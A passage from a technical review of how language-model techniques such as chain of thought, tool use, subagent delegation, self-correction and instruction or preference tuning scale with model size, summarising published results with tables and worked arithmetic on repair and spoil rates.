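The gains from training and repeated sampling can add up, or more than add up, when training teaches the model to find solutions it could not find before. Distillation does this most reliably. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked solutions, using the same base model and dataset. On the Minerva test, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8 percent to 36.0 percent), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9 percent to 55.2 percent).

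Training can also preserve the variety that makes repeated sampling useful. Chen and colleagues designed a method that concentrates updates on problems the model rarely or never solves. The table compares this method and Cai and colleagues' curriculum with standard reinforcement learning (GRPO). In the table, sampling means 256 attempts with a perfect selector.

| Test and training method | Neither | Training | Sampling | Both | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain |
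|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Chen and colleagues)** | | | | | | |
| Standard | 7.4% | 10.8% | 53.3% | 46.7% | 49.3 | 39.3 |
| Focus on unsolved problems | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 63.3% | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| **AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B (Cai and colleagues)** | | | | | | |
| Standard | 1.1% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 26.7% | 37.8 | 25.6 |
| Curriculum with a teacher | 1.1% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 52.2% | 47.8 | 51.1 |

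In both experiments, the changed method turned a shortfall into a small surplus. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so 10 points are three problems, and the surplus could be chance. On the larger OlympiadBench test, Chen and colleagues' method kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5 percent and raised single-attempt accuracy by 8.6 points. The method avoided a loss at 256 attempts, but the gains from training and repeated sampling still overlapped completely there. Standard training raised single-attempt accuracy more, by 11.1 points.

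A third route is to train the selector. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes small reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning to read a set of candidate answers and pick the best. They beat majority voting, came close to models about five times their size, and could also select among candidates from stronger models. This training makes sampling more valuable because extra answers don't help without a way to choose among them. In the worked example, a random pick from the untrained model's twenty answers would score 15 percent, the same as a single attempt.

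## Reasoning prompts and tool use that help only larger models

Early studies of chain of thought and tool use found that neither helped the smallest models much. Developers have since trained much smaller models to reason in writing and to use tools, so how large a model must be to benefit depends heavily on its training and the task.

### The original thresholds

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed eight solved maths problems before each test question. One version of the prompt gave only the answers to these examples, and the other also gave the working. These are some of the scores on GSM8K:

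| Model | Parameters | Answers only | Chain of thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
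| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning steps. Size predicted the gain only roughly, since PaLM gained 20 points with 62 billion parameters and LaMDA gained only 8 with 137 billion.

Schick and colleagues found a much lower threshold for tools in *Toolformer* (2023). They fine-tuned four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and the larger GPT-J to use a calculator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search engine. Below about 775 million parameters, tools made little difference to scores, except that some models benefited from the search engine, which is easier to use. The benefit was still large for GPT-J. In the main experiment, which included two more tools, its score rose from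 14.8 to 40.4 percent on ASDiv, a set of maths word problems.

Part of the difficulty was getting a model to call a tool at all. When GPT-J always wrote its most likely next word, it used a tool on 8.5 percent of the questions in one trivia set and gained 0.4 points. Schick and colleagues then let it call a tool whenever the start of a call was among its ten most likely next words. It used a tool on every question and gained 7.4 points.

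### Three claims about size

The statement that a technique "needs a large model" can mean that it fails below some size, that its gain keeps rising with size, or that its gain peaks and then falls. PaLM's results fit different claims on different tests. The table shows the change in points from chain of thought:

| PaLM parameters | One-step problems (SingleOp) | Multi-step problems (MultiArith) | Harder multi-step problems (GSM8K) |
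|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | +4.8 | +11.6 | −0.8 |
| 62 billion | −2.3 | +66.4 | +20.3 |
| 540 billion | 0.0 | +52.5 | +39.0 |

On GSM8K, chain of thought failed with the smallest model and then helped more as model size increased. On MultiArith, the gain in score peaked at 62 billion parameters, partly because the largest model already solved 42 percent of the problems without chain of thought. The share of errors removed did not peak there, rising from 72 percent at 62 billion parameters to 91 percent with the largest model. On one-step problems, the larger models had little room to improve.

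### How gradual improvement can look like a threshold

The success rates of consecutive steps multiply, as they do for the digits of a five-digit answer. A technique that needs five correct steps in a row works 3 percent of the time if each step succeeds 50 percent of the time, 59 percent if each succeeds 90 percent of the time, and 77 percent if each succeeds 95 percent of the time. A steady rise in skill can therefore look like a threshold.

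The same calculation explains why chain of thought can do harm. Suppose a model gets 5 percent of problems right when it answers directly. If it writes out five steps and gets each one right 50 percent of the time, it does worse than that. It needs about 55 percent accuracy per step to break even, or about 74 percent if the problem takes ten steps.

Wei and colleagues' results on a simple letter puzzle show that the size threshold rises with the length of the task. The models had to join the last letters of the words in a name. PaLM with 62 billion parameters solved 85 percent of two-word names, 60 percent of three-word names and 13 percent of four-word names, while PaLM with 540 billion parameters solved 63 percent of four-word names. If each letter were equally hard, 85 percent on two words would imply about 72 percent on four, so the extra steps alone do not explain the smaller model's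 drop. The longer names also differed from the examples in the prompt, which all had two words.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete from its accuracy on each step. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a model has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps without a mistake. That is about 7 steps at 90 percent accuracy, 14 at 95 percent and 69 at 99 percent. Small improvements in accuracy per step therefore add the most steps for models that are already reliable.

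To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best one's accuracy fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn declined as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The researchers confirmed this by inserting wrong totals into the conversation.

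### Other explanations for the thresholds

A model that is weak at one kind of reasoning step can score poorly even if it handles the other steps well. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, gained only 0.9 points from chain of thought on ASDiv. When Wei and colleagues used software to redo the arithmetic in its reasoning, its score rose from 16.9 to 34.3 percent. The same correction did not help the largest PaLM model. Chain of thought and a calculator were therefore complementary at UL2's size, where chain of thought alone barely helped.

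Reasoning prompts hurt small models partly because the models fail to give a valid answer. AQuA questions have five options, so random guessing scores 20 percent. The smallest LaMDA model scored 23.5 percent answering directly and 8.3 percent with chain of thought, which suggests that many of its replies contained no valid choice. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached an answer. However, Sinha and colleagues checked for such errors and found that they were not the main cause of failure in the running-total task.

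Training data also matters. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions a suspicion that models acquire chain-of-thought ability from training on computer code. Codex, which OpenAI trained on code, gained more from chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K than GPT-3 (43 points against 31), but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the code.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Scale or Reason?*. They had a large model answer each training question twice, with and without written reasoning, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other. Whether reasoning helped the 0.5-billion-parameter model depended on the training data. Reasoning raised its score on open-ended maths from 17.7 to 22.4 percent when the training questions were general, but lowered it from 14.5 to 9.2 percent when they were a smaller set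 of maths questions.

The evidence about instruction tuning is less direct. The GPT-3 models that Wei and colleagues used were probably instruction-tuned, yet chain of thought still lowered the score of the 6.7-billion-parameter version. Boizard and colleagues trained both groups of models on answers to the same questions, so instruction tuning alone cannot explain the difference between the groups.

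Scoring only the final answer exaggerates jumps in performance with scale, as it does for other emergent abilities, but some limits on smaller models may be real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a Transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. This limit depends on depth, which is related to parameter count but distinct from it.

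### How the thresholds moved

Even in early results, fine-tuning lowered the model size at which step-by-step reasoning helps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 68 billion parameters as the threshold for chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems. It also lists a model with 40 million parameters that could add eight-digit numbers after fine-tuning on written-out working.

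Boizard and colleagues' results show where the threshold lay by 2025 for models trained on general questions. Each cell gives the score after training on plain answers, then the score after training on reasoning.

| Parameters | Maths, open-ended | General, open-ended | General, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 → 22.4 | 24.9 → 41.3 | 49.6 → 43.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 → 43.7 | 37.0 → 60.5 | 65.2 → 65.0 |
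| 3 billion | 39.9 → 55.4 | 52.2 → 64.7 | 72.0 → 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 → 66.3 | 56.4 → 70.4 | 79.1 → 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 → 74.7 | 66.1 → 74.2 | 82.3 → 90.4 |

On general multiple-choice questions, reasoning started to help between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the gain kept rising with model size. On general open-ended questions, reasoning helped at every size, but the gain peaked at 1.5 billion parameters. It also peaks there when measured in log-odds or as the share of errors removed.

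A technique can improve a model of a given size and still not justify the extra compute. The reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times longer than the plain ones, so both training and use took more compute. For the same compute, a larger model trained on plain answers usually did at least as well. Reasoning became competitive only on open-ended tasks, starting at about 7 billion parameters.

In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Qwen3's optional reasoning mode raised scores on hard problems from 6.9 to 29.2 percent at 1.7 billion parameters, from 14.0 to 47.7 percent at 8 billion, and from 14.9 to 51.0 percent at 32 billion. The gain grew from 22 to 36 points, but in log-odds it was nearly constant, at 1.7 to 1.8. On easy questions, the gain shrank from 4.8 to 1.6 points because even the smallest model scored 89 percent.

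Larger models may also need less written reasoning on easy questions. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that, at the start of reasoning on general-knowledge questions, researchers could read the final answer more accurately from a larger model's internal activity than from a smaller one's.

The model size at which Qwen3's reasoning mode starts to help varies between tasks. In *IndicIFEval* (2026), which tests whether models follow instructions in Indian languages, reasoning added about 5 to 8 points at most sizes but nothing at 0.6 billion parameters. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), long reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's text classification score by only 0.3 points, compared with 5.3 points for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

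Small models can also learn to use tools. *Tool-R0* (2026) describes models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters that learned to call tools by practising on tasks they generated themselves, and the smaller models gained the most points. Long tasks with many tools are harder. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), models with 4 and 7 billion parameters performed poorly even with a more structured harness, but came close to leading models after reinforcement learning. One method of loading tools lowered the score of Kimi, a far larger model, which the paper attributes to a lack of training with that format.

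### Long tasks and delegation

Models can complete much longer tasks when they reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues found that, without chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps of the running-total task in a single reply. DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, completed more than 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Any size threshold for long tasks therefore depends on the task length the researcher chooses.

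Delegation, in which a model hands parts of a task to separate model runs called subagents, still works much better for some models than others. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored very long inputs outside the model and let it write code to search and divide them. They tested this setup with and without the option to pass pieces to subagents.

| Test | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with subagents | Qwen3-Coder alone | Qwen3-Coder with subagents |
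|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 88.0 | 91.3 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| Combining many entries | 36.0 | 56.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries | 43.9 | 58.0 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

Delegation helped GPT-5 on all four tests but lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on two. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, so the drop probably wasn't due to small size. It made many more syntax errors in its code, and these errors spread when subagents delegated in turn. Training helped here too, as fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 1,000 examples of delegation improved its results by a median of 28 percent.

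In *The Harness Effect*, Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) measured six models' success on delegated tasks, which ranged from 0.42 for Qwen 3.6 to 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.86 for Palmyra X6. They work for Writer, which makes both Palmyra and the harness. They had no comparison without delegation, so their results show which models can delegate reliably, but not whether delegation improves the models' work.

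Even models that can delegate often do so when it doesn't help. In *MS-Eval* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol called subagents on 93.5 percent of the tasks that did not need them, and delegation made its results worse overall. Claude Fable 5 used subagents in 89 percent of its runs in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), but the harness that offered them changed its score by less than a point.

The structure of the task may matter more than the strength of the model. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Use Subagents* that subagents tend to help when a task splits into nearly independent parts, while a single agent is often better when the steps depend closely on one another. Delegation also requires the main model to pass on the right information. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Delegation* that delegation could substantially lower accuracy on questions about events after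 the main model's training data ended. The same model did much better when it used the tools directly.

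## Self-correction and its dependence on model strength

Self-correction is another technique that early studies tied to strong models. The model answers a question, is prompted to check its answer, and then keeps or revises it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two sources of feedback. Internal feedback comes only from the model itself, as when it rereads its own proof. External feedback comes from people, other models or tools, as when a programming agent runs tests and reads the error messages.

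### Repaired and spoiled answers

Self-correction can fix wrong answers, but it can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of problems correctly at first, then spoils a share *b* of those right answers and fixes a share *c* of the wrong ones. Its accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ab*. If *b* is 10 percent and *c* is 20 percent, a model that starts at 50 percent accuracy fixes 10 answers per 100 problems and spoils 5, so it gains 5 points. A model with the same rates that starts at 80 percent accuracy fixes 4 and spoils 8, so it loses 4 points.

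Checking therefore raises accuracy only if the repair rate *c* is greater than *b* × *a*/(1 − *a*), where *b* is the spoiling rate and *a* is the model's accuracy before checking. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that this requirement rises steeply with accuracy. The repair rate must be more than 3 times the spoiling rate for a model at 75 percent, and more than 19 times for a model at 95 percent. A stronger model therefore has to be much better at leaving right answers alone to avoid losing accuracy. At 95 percent, a model that spoils more than one in 19 right answers loses accuracy even if it repairs every error. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) gives the same rule for deciding whether to continue.

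If *b* and *c* stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches *c*/(*b* + *c*), whatever its starting value. In the example, this limit is 67 percent, so repeated checking raises the weaker model's accuracy and lowers the stronger one's. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) reports evidence that the rates stay roughly constant. It is hard to improve both rates at once by prompting, since *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) found a trade-off between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones.

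### Early gains and their causes

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, up to four times. This helped GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on six of seven tasks. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first drafts in 74.6 percent of comparisons, and GPT-3.5's in 63.6 percent. On the seventh task, maths, no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT said everything looked good for 94 percent of its maths solutions. The maths gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

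The method failed with a weaker model, Vicuna-13B. The model often did not produce feedback in the required format, and even when given ready-made feedback, it tended to repeat its draft or invent a conversation. Madaan and colleagues suspected its training on conversations was the cause, so the failure is not clear evidence of a size threshold.

Huang and colleagues then showed that earlier gains in reasoning from self-correction depended on answer labels. In the earlier experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revision once they matched, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds of revision, with and without labels.

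| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with labels | Revised, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Labels force *b* to zero, so the second column of results gives *c*, the share of errors repaired. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 repaired 35 percent of its errors and GPT-4 repaired 44 percent (four of its nine errors in a sample of 200 problems). On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 repaired more than GPT-4, 57 percent compared with 19 percent. But that test is multiple choice, so telling a model its answer is wrong rules out one option and improves its next guess.

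In its first round of self-correction without labels on GSM8K, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 183. Reitich points out that it must therefore have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, so *b*, the share of right answers it made wrong, was between 4 and 9 percent. If it again corrected four of its nine errors, it would have improved overall only if it had made fewer than four right answers wrong, or about 2 percent.

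Some of the gains outside reasoning also came from weak first drafts. In one Self-Refine task, the model must write text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44 to 67 percent. When Huang and colleagues wrote a better prompt for the first draft, that draft scored 81.8 percent and revision lowered the score to 75.1. They also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K, below the 88.2 percent from majority voting.

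Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research on self-correction and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables it in general tasks. Prompting alone did work on some unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers split into separate parts. Self-correction also worked with reliable external feedback or large-scale fine-tuning. They considered generating feedback to be the bottleneck.

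### Training a model to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two Gemini models to revise their answers without external feedback at test time. Plain reinforcement learning on two attempts did not teach this, because a model could earn just as much reward by improving its first answer and then leaving it unchanged. The first stage of their method, SCoRe, trains the model's second answer while keeping its first answer close to what the original model would write. The second stage trains both answers, with a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty for making a correct answer wrong.

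| Model and test | First answer | Second answer | *b* (spoiled) | *c* (repaired) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| The same with SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval (programming) | 53.7% | 56.7% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| The same with SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 5.7% | 31.9% |

On MATH, most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. If only that rate had changed, the original model would have gained about 3 points from self-correction instead of losing 11. If it had only fixed wrong answers at the new, higher rate, it would still have lost about 9. On HumanEval, fixing more wrong answers made the bigger difference.

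Trained self-correction also added to the gain from majority voting. With a budget of 32 answers per problem, voting alone gained 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers and revising each one before the vote gained 10.5.

### Results from newer models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested internal feedback on more recent models and published how many answers changed in each direction. The table gives the resulting rates for two of the tests. SAT problems require true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, here limited to those without answer options.

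| Model | BBEH, first answer | *b* | *c* | Change in points | SAT, first answer | *b* | *c* | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17.0% | 24% | 15% | +8.6 | 34.6% | 6% | 50% | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 24% | 14% | +3.2 | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | +18.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 7% | 22% | +11.7 | 78.6% | 1% | 68% | +14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2% | 25% | 24% | +5.2 | 60.7% | 1% | 57% | +22.2 |
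| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 0.5% | 9% | +1.4 | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | +3.0 |

Every model gained on both tests, in contrast to the losses in 2023. Gemini 3 Pro gained on BBEH only because it changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. If it had fixed and spoiled answers at Claude Haiku 4.5's rates, it would have lost about 16 points. It also fixed the smallest share of its BBEH errors, whereas on SAT the models with better first answers tended to fix a larger share. Stronger models may therefore fix a larger share of their errors where checking is easy and a smaller share where it is not.

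Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting, so voting over a few extra samples might produce some of these gains. The gains also don't extend to every subject. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without a reasoning mode revised their answers and spoiled 342 correct ones while fixing 233 wrong ones. Checking an answer in this field often takes nearly as much knowledge as finding it. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percent on easy questions and 1.1 percent on hard ones. The larger drop on easy questions fits the formula, since they leave more right answers to spoil and fewer errors to fix.

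Models trained to reason already check their work while writing a single answer. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) examined solutions that went wrong, changed course and reached the right answer. Ordinary models mostly changed course after an explicit error, such as a contradiction. Reasoning models also expressed doubt about steps before any error appeared.

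A separate round of checking adds little. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, with up to five turns to improve each answer. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist. Without feedback, changes in score ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6, and even GPT-5 rose only from 27.5 to 29.1 percent. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70 percent less reasoning after the first turn. In its first revision, it got wrong about 6 percent of what it had previously got right and corrected about 3 percent of what it had got wrong.

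### Finding an error and repairing it

Lee and colleagues also separated finding faults from fixing them. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the checklist but not how to meet it, its final score rose from 31.3 to 75.8 percent. They concluded that models can often fix an answer but can't tell what needs fixing. However, many checklists came from reference answers, so the items may have revealed part of the solution as well as what needed fixing.

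Other evidence conflicts on whether models struggle to find errors or to repair them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites earlier work by Tyen and colleagues in which models could repair an error once they knew its location but could not reliably find it. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), repair was itself a serious limit for GPT-4o-mini on the problems tested. The model repaired only 16.9 percent of its wrong solutions when told that they were wrong, and 19.9 percent when given hints about where the errors were.

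Weaker models sometimes repair a larger share of their errors. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, using only the errors each one had made:

| Model | First answer | Errors recognised | Errors repaired (*c*) | Highest *b* without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 81.5% | 26.8% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.2% |
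| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 56.7% | 16.7% | 1.1% |

The last column is calculated from the formula because Li did not measure *b*. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired five, so its true repair rate could be anywhere from 6 to 35 percent, which overlaps the ranges for the other two. The recognition rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often each model calls a correct solution wrong, since a model that calls every solution wrong would recognise 100 percent of its errors.

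Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. GPT-3.5 classified 62 percent of its own errors as miscalculations, while DeepSeek classified 22 percent of its own that way. If this is right, a stronger model can be better at repairing every kind of error and still repair a smaller share overall. Suppose a weak model fails 300 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and repairs 30 percent of the easy errors and none of the hard ones. It repairs 22.5 percent of its errors overall. A strong model that fails 20 easy problems and 80 hard ones, and repairs 50 percent of the easy errors and 5 percent of the hard ones, repairs 14 percent overall.

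Comparing models is fairer when the errors they must correct are not their own. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and let them continue. Success rates dropped by an average of 78.1 percent for models below 30 billion parameters and 41.7 percent for larger ones, excluding DeepSeek-R1, whose success rate barely dropped. Stronger models also locate errors more precisely, according to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026). Its method divides reasoning into separate thoughts so that a model can return to the point just before the first bad one and try again.

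### Feedback from tests and other models

External feedback helps only if it is better than the model's own judgement. Reitich had two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing each other's solutions. Mistral improved from 34.6 to 85.2 percent, correcting 80 percent of its wrong answers and changing 6 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Llama fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent because it corrected only 40 percent of its wrong answers and changed 27 percent of its right ones to wrong ones. Mistral's improved score was barely higher than Llama's original score, so the exchange added little to what the stronger model could do alone.

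Program tests are more reliable, but models differ in how well they use the results. *CCTU* (2026) measures how often models repair faulty tool use after detailed feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 65 percent of its errors, and OpenAI's o3 repaired 19 percent. Turning on a reasoning mode helped some models and hurt others, apparently because some persisted with a wrong approach.

Repair and repeated sampling also solve some of the same tasks. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studied programs that GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised in response to feedback. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed, so a few more samples and a test could have solved many of the recovered tasks. About half of the total improvement came in the first revision, and a large share of the programs that never recovered stayed identical for ten attempts.

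### How much depends on model strength

Weak models can also gain from self-correction, contrary to the claim that only sufficiently strong models do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, four of the models that Stav and colleagues tested scored 17 percent or less before self-correction, then changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. They still gained 2.5 to 7 points because they had few right answers to lose. A gain therefore does not prove that a model can verify its work.

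Stronger models make better use of good feedback. With full feedback in RefineBench, Llama 3.1 gained 29 points at 8 billion parameters and 65 at 70 billion, while Claude Opus 4.1 gained 80. Without feedback, verification matters most for models with high initial accuracy, because they improve only if they change very few correct answers to wrong ones.

Training can provide much of that restraint without a larger model, as SCoRe did for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In RefineBench, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B gained 1.4 points without feedback, while the ordinary version lost 1.6. Such training may work better on larger models. *ScRPO* (2025) trained two reasoning models on their own past errors, and the 7-billion-parameter model learned to correct substantially more of them than the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

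The number of errors a model has left limits how much it can gain from self-correction, however well it judges its answers. If Gemini 3 Pro had changed no correct answers to wrong ones on BBEH, it would have gained 1.8 points instead of 1.4. Its 1.4-point gain is smaller than Claude Haiku 4.5's 3.2 points, but it removed 7 percent of Gemini's errors, compared with 4 percent of Haiku's.

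## Instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning across model sizes

Whether further training helps large models more than small ones depends on what researchers measure. Suppose reinforcement learning takes a small model from 30 to 50 percent on a maths test in 1,000 steps and a large model from 60 to 75 percent in 500 steps, after which neither improves. The large model reaches a higher final score and learns faster, at 3 points per 100 steps against 2, but the small model gains more in total, 20 points against 15. Studies that apply one training recipe to several model sizes often emphasise one of these measures, so their conclusions can differ without contradicting each other.

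### Instruction tuning and limited capacity

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote 62 existing language datasets as instructions and tuned LaMDA, a pretrained Google model, on them to produce FLAN. They tested FLAN only on kinds of task left out of its training, to see whether it could follow instructions in general. They compared five model sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters, each tuned on about 40 tasks. Tuning substantially improved results on unseen kinds of task at 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened them at 8 billion and below. Changing the score scale would not change which sizes improved and which got worse.

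Wei and colleagues suggested that learning 40 tasks takes up a small model's entire capacity, which leaves it worse at new tasks. A large model also uses some capacity on the 40 tasks, but it learns to follow instructions and has enough capacity left to apply that skill to new ones. This is one possible explanation, and they did not test it directly.

Size alone does not seem to explain why models of about 8 billion parameters got worse. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that a similar method improved results on unseen tasks in models with as few as 3 billion parameters. Its main model, the 11-billion-parameter T0, beat the 137-billion-parameter FLAN on two tests, roughly matched it on two and lost on two. Two differences are that T0 has a separate part for reading the input and that its pretraining began with filling in missing words instead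 of predicting the next one.

The capacity explanation also implies that more tasks should do more damage to small models. In 2022, Chung and colleagues expanded the FLAN collection to more than 1,800 tasks, including examples with written-out reasoning, and used it to tune models as large as the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tuned five sizes of Google's T5 model on between 8 tasks and the whole collection. For every size except the smallest, scores on MMLU, which was not in the training data, kept rising as they added tasks. Even T5-Base, with about 250 million parameters, showed no sign of running out of capacity. If 40 tasks can use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,800 should have exceeded the capacity of one about a thirtieth of that size.

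Tasks did compete for capacity when models were tested on tasks included in every training mixture. Scores on these tasks peaked when the mixture contained around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less. Limited capacity may therefore affect how well a small model retains specific tasks more than how well it handles new ones. This doesn't fully settle what happened with FLAN, because T5 has a different design and the experiment compared models tuned on few tasks with models tuned on many, not tuned models with untuned ones.

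Better training data helped considerably at a size where the original FLAN recipe might have done harm. Longpre and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on the 2021 and 2022 collections:

| Test (no worked examples in the prompt) | 2021 collection | 2022 collection | 2022 without reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen in training | 68.4 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Chain-of-thought tasks | 24.6 | 35.8 | 28.8 |
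| MMLU | 41.4 | 50.3 | 47.5 |

Adding reasoning data raised the chain-of-thought score by 7 points without lowering the other two scores. Training a small model on a mixture of prompts with and without worked examples improved its results on both kinds, although the researchers had also expected a trade-off between them.

### Preference tuning and the quality of the feedback

Preference tuning produced a similar split between small and large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tuned models of up to 52 billion parameters to give answers that people preferred. On seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and language, without worked examples in the prompt, tuning lowered the average score of small models and raised it for those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Programming scores followed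 the same pattern in models that had first been trained on Python code, although the preference data contained little code.

A better prompt can provide much of what the large models gained from tuning. When the prompt included worked examples, the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did about as well after tuning as before. On the programming test, a suitable prompt helped an untuned model slightly more than preference tuning did. Tuning may therefore have taught these models what kind of answer to give more than it added to their knowledge or skill.

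Limited capacity could explain the losses in small models. Bai and colleagues found that small reward models had more trouble than large ones learning to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness. When they gave harmlessness ten times its original weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. But they noted that the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better.

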